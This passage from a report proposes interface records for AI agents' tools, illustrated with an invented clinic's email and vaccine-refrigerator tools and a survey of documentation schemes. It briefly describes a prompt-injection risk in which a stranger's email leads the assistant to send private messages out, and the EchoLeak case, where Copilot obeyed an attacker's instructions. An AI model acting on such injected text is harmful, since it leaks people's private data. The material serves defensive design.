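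| Failure | What happens if a call fails or no reply arrives? | Test |
| Reversibility | Can anyone undo the effect, and how fast? | Test where this is safe; otherwise trust |
| Logs | Who keeps which log, and for how long? | Test your own; trust other companies' |
| Tests | What did someone test, and what did nobody test? | Repeat the tests; trust the list of gaps |
| Review triggers | Which changes require a new decision? | Enforce for changes software can detect; trust for the rest |

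The effects field records what the tool's author declares, plus whatever the clinic finds. It should also distinguish what a tool can do from what it has done. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), which drew on 23 experts, recommends that reports on security incidents with AI agents include both possible and actual tool use. It compares agents to Android apps, which often request more permissions than they use. If the clinic's logs show that the assistant hasn't used a permission for months, the clinic can withdraw it.

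The authority field should state which identity the agent used for each tool call, as Pustozerova and colleagues ask. An agent may act with a particular employee's permissions or through its own account, and an investigator has to know which it was in order to tell whether someone bypassed the access controls. The field also needs an expiry date.

The deployer and the tool provider may both hold logs of the same call. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggests that the deployer's logs are better for understanding how a tool affected the agent, while the tool provider's logs may reveal more about the effects of the tool itself. How long each company keeps its logs also matters. The AI Act requires at least six months for high-risk systems, but Pustozerova and colleagues warn that this period may end before anyone notices an attack planted gradually.

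The list of tests has to include tests nobody has done. Otherwise, a reader can't tell an untested property from one that somebody tested but forgot to record. The AI Agent Index has this problem with developers' public documents.

### What published schemes cover

AI Cards, a format for documenting AI systems under the AI Act, breaks Annex IV into numbered items. It splits point 1(b), on outside hardware and software, into eight. Four cover the name and "details" of software the system interacts with, and of software it can be used to interact with. The other four cover hardware in the same way. This keeps separate two categories in the annex that a provider could easily merge. But a provider could write almost anything under "details", and the items follow an earlier wording of the annex that did not mention other AI systems.

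Spain's AI supervisory agency, in its non-binding guide to technical documentation (AESIA, 2025), asks providers for more specific information: the format and type of the data, the communication channel, where outside software runs and who owns it. It also asks for a unique identifier for any device or program that supplies data. A separate list under point 1(c) covers component versions and the dates of updates.

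A provider could complete AESIA's checklist for the refrigerator by writing that the system sends a number over Wi-Fi to the controller's programming interface. The checklist doesn't specifically require the provider to state whether the number is in Celsius or Fahrenheit, and confusing the two could destroy the vaccines. The lists for point 1(b) also have no items on authority, trust in returned content, behaviour on failure or reversibility. They have no separate part for other AI systems, so the supplier's sales agent would go under software, where no item covers whose interests it serves. Other sections of the guide cover risk management and human oversight for the system as a whole, not for each interface.

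*AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) is the closest published scheme to an interface record. It extends the software bill of materials to cover what an agent may do. Its ten groups of fields include each tool's source, permissions and side effects, as well as memory, approval steps, delegation to other agents and logs. Writers can mark a field as unknown or not applicable.

Dutta and Moharir described 13 open-source agents in this format and then made 33 changes to the descriptions, such as adding a tool, removing an approval step or turning off logging. Their software identified the type of every change. This would be useful when a developer updates an agent and its record together, but the software detects only changes to the record, so it would miss a change in a server's behavior that nobody had recorded.

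They also report that their scheme covers 14 of 16 capabilities, compared with one to two for existing bills of materials. That comparison is less informative, because the older formats were never meant to record many of the 16, such as tool permissions and approval steps. Their field groups do not include units, reversibility, forbidden combinations or a list of tests. The closest item to behaviour on failure is an emergency stop.

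Other schemes cover parts of the record. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes a minimal entry for an MCP server with a name, version, hash, list of permissions and signature. Software can generate or check all five, but none of them shows what the server is for or whether to believe what it returns. *AgentStripes* (2026) is a checklist for whole agents that covers documented limits, pinned versions, least privilege and automated tests. One item requires that the agent get a useful message when a tool call fails, but if the call was a payment, the clinic would also need to know whether the money had been sent.

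*Policy Cards* (2025) criticizes model cards and system cards for only describing a system without setting binding rules for its use. An interface record needs both descriptions, such as "the controller measures in Fahrenheit", and rules, such as "a nurse approves every change". A rule is much more useful if the host enforces it.

### Two completed records

The entries below are invented, like the clinic.

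| Field | send_email | set_fridge_temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Parties and owners | Email provider runs the service; office manager owns the record | Refrigerator's maker supplies the controller; head nurse owns the record |
| Purpose | Writing to suppliers about orders, never to patients | Restoring the 5 °C target after maintenance |
| Version | Connector 2.3, approved 1 December 2026; the provider can change its servers at any time | Driver 1.1 and firmware 4.2, approved 1 December 2026 |
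| Inputs, outputs and units | Address, subject and text; returns a message number | Target in °C, which the driver converts to °F; returns the measured temperature in °C |
| Effects | A message leaves the clinic. Found in tests: the connector adds every recipient to the shared contacts | The refrigerator warms or cools. Found in tests: each change mutes the door alarm for 10 minutes |
| Authority | Clinic's account. Listed suppliers only, unless a nurse approves a new address. Expires 31 March 2027 | Head nurse approves each change. Controller accepts 36 to 46 °F (2.2 to 7.8 °C). Expires 31 March 2027 |
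| Returned content | A number from the email provider. Bounced messages arrive through read_inbox | A reading from the controller's sensor, to compare with the separate data logger |
| Forbidden combinations | read_inbox, unless the rule in the combination entry applies | Any session that has read outside email |
| Failure | The message may have gone out, so check the sent folder before trying again | The controller returns to 41 °F (5 °C) if it loses contact; alert the head nurse |
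| Reversibility | None after delivery | The target, within minutes; frozen vaccines, never |
| Logs | Host: text and approval, 12 months. Provider: delivery, 90 days | Host: request and approval, 12 months. Data logger: temperatures, 3 years |
| Tests | Done: address limit, lost reply. Not done: attacks that adapt to the defences | Done: units, with the refrigerator empty. Not done: power cut during a change |
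| Review triggers | New owner, hostname or tool description | New firmware, a repair, or any reading outside 2 to 8 °C |

Both effects that the clinic found in tests weaken a safeguard. If the host took its list of permitted suppliers from the shared contacts, a nurse who approved one message to a stranger would unknowingly permit all later ones. If the alarm is silent for 10 minutes after each change, somebody has to check that the door is shut.

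The clinic can also enforce less of the email record than of the refrigerator record. It can refuse new firmware for the refrigerator until someone has tested it, but it can't stop the email provider from updating its own servers. For those servers, the version field shows only what the clinic believed on the day of approval.

From the refrigerator's record, the clinic could write this description for the model:

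> This tool sets the vaccine refrigerator's target temperature to a value from 2.2 to 7.8 °C. Callers may use it only to restore 5 °C after maintenance, and they need the head nurse's approval. It also mutes the door alarm for 10 minutes. If no reply arrives, the caller must not repeat the call and must alert the head nurse.

The description leaves out the firmware version, the logs and the untested power cut, none of which would help the model decide whether to make the call.

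#### An entry for a combination

The combination of read_inbox and send_email needs its own entry, because each tool's effects field covers only that tool. Together, the two can supply all three parts of the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Tools | read_inbox and send_email |
| What could happen | A stranger's email leads the assistant to send contracts or other private messages out of the clinic |
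| Rule | Once the assistant has read outside email, a nurse approves any message to a new address, from a prompt that shows the full text |
| Enforce, test or trust | The host enforces the prompt; the clinic trusts the nurse to read it |
| What the rule does not stop | Theft by a listed supplier, or by someone who has taken over its account |
| Tests | Done: the host blocks an unapproved message. Not done: theft through a listed address |
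| Review triggers | Any new tool that reads outsiders' text or sends data out |

Software can help find such pairs. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) proposes a bill of materials for MCP servers that records each tool's role as a source, which brings data in, or a sink, which sends data out. It also records high-risk parameters and approval steps. *AgentFlow* (2026) builds a graph of dependencies from an agent's code, and recommends that inventories show which agents can call which tools, which resources the tools reach and which safeguards protect the most consequential actions. A program could use information like this to list every route from a stranger's text to an outgoing message. Someone would still have to decide which routes are acceptable, since an assistant that answers suppliers' emails needs such a route to do its job.

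### Tools that nobody can describe in full

For a browser, the clinic can record only the limits: which sites the browser can open, where it is logged in, whether it can submit forms or download files, and how much it can spend. Software can enforce all of these.

The log then shows what the browser did, but its entries can be hard to interpret because of what Pustozerova and colleagues call the semantic gap between low-level events and their meaning. An investigator can't tell from a log entry for a click at position 512, 742 that the model pressed "Approve". The record should therefore require the host to log the button's label, or at least a screenshot.

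Recording limits works less well when the limits are wide. If the browser can open every site and is logged in to the clinic's bank, all anyone can accurately record is that its possible effects are nearly unlimited. This still helps the office manager, who may decide to log the browser out of the bank before approving the connection.

### Records that help attackers

A complete record of send_email would help an attacker. It would include the addresses the tool can email without approval, and the list of missing tests would show where to try first.

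The clinic can split each record into a public part and a restricted part. The purpose, units, effects and reversibility can usually be public, while the address list, credential details, logs and untested attacks should stay restricted. The model's description belongs in the public part, because an attacker may be able to get the model to repeat it. Dutta and Moharir's format similarly stores a hash of the prompt, which shows whether the text has changed without revealing it. Ezell and colleagues recommend that incident reports contain basic facts about each tool, and that developers keep fuller details of how the agent used it for investigators who request them.

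Attackers can also exploit incident reports. Pustozerova and colleagues describe a case in which someone attacks a company only so that the resulting report will reveal the company's secrets. They suggest different levels of detail for publication, for reproducing an incident and for court, but they leave open how much should be disclosed.

Secrecy also makes a system harder for outsiders to check. Ezell and colleagues found that the public advisories on the EchoLeak flaw in Copilot described what happened but omitted the logs, the model's reasoning and the documentation of Copilot's defences. Without these, outsiders can't establish why Copilot complied with the attacker's instructions or judge whether Microsoft's fix was adequate. The clinic should therefore restrict only what would help an attacker more than it would help the people checking the system. It needn't hide a spending limit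 that software enforces, for example, because the limit still works when everyone knows the amount.

### Records that become paperwork

People may fill in records once, copy them from one tool to the next and never open them again. Model cards, short documents that describe an AI model, give some reason for this worry. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) analysed the 32,111 cards that were on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, as of October 2022. Of these cards, 74.3% had a section on training, but only 17.4% had one on limitations and 15.4% had one on evaluation. Pustozerova and colleagues also warn that too much administrative work can lead to failures.

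The best remedy is to generate fields automatically when the code already contains the information. Software can fill in the version, input schema, hash and permissions each time a developer releases an update. It may also be able to draft the effects field. *CAREFUL-Bench* (2026) describes Contract2Tool, a system that infers a tool's effects and risks from its schema, documentation and traces from before and after a call.

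Two findings suggest that automation helps with documentation. Only 2.0% of the model cards that Liang and colleagues studied had a section on environmental impact, but tools for building models appeared to have written about 85% of those sections automatically. These sections were becoming more common, while most others were becoming rarer. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) tested DocML, a tool that links a model card to the notebook in which a developer writes code. Participants without DocML spent considerable time comparing two sets of documentation. With DocML, all but two participants avoided inconsistencies between them.

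A generated record can still be wrong or incomplete. No program can extract from the code why the clinic wants a connection, how far it trusts a supplier, or which tests it skipped. It would also copy a tool author's false description into the record, so the clinic has to test for itself what the tool does.

Writing these records is manageable for a small system. Liang and colleagues wrote detailed model cards of about 600 words in an average of 40 minutes each. At that rate, the clinic could write its six records in four hours. The tests would take longer, but the clinic should run most of them anyway. A company with thousands of connections can't realistically write every record by hand, so it would make sense to write full ones only for tools that can spend money, send data out, change equipment or bring in text from outsiders.

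### Whether documentation changes behaviour

The evidence is strongest for models. Wang and colleagues found that wording affects which tool a model chooses. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) trained small models to ask for confirmation before risky actions. A model trained without labels for the tools' effects learned to ask based on the tools' names, and lost much of this habit when the tools were unfamiliar. One of the training methods therefore includes the labels in the tool descriptions.

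There is little evidence that documentation helps people notice problems. Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, gave 23 engineers a facial recognition task with several ethical problems built in. Eleven of them, chosen at random, also received a datasheet, a document that describes where a dataset came from and what it contains. During the task, 7 of those 11 raised an ethical issue without prompting, compared with 4 of the 12 who had no datasheet. The result is encouraging, but with so few people, a gap at least this large in the datasheet's favour would arise by chance about 15% of the time. Only four of the seven were reading the datasheet when they raised their first issue.

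In a larger experiment, Liang and colleagues added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and compared their weekly downloads with those of similar models. Downloads rose by 29.0% in one batch of 16 models. In the other batch of 26, they rose by 2.2%, about the same as in the comparison group, although a US holiday may have hidden an effect. Even a clear increase would show only that documentation makes a model more popular, since people might download a well-documented model without reading about its limitations.

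None of these experiments measured whether documentation prevented harm, and none tested an interface record. The clinic should therefore start with the entries for protections that work even if nobody reads the record, such as the controller's range of 36 to 46 °F, which protects the vaccines. The muted door alarm is a danger until somebody reads its entry and checks the door.
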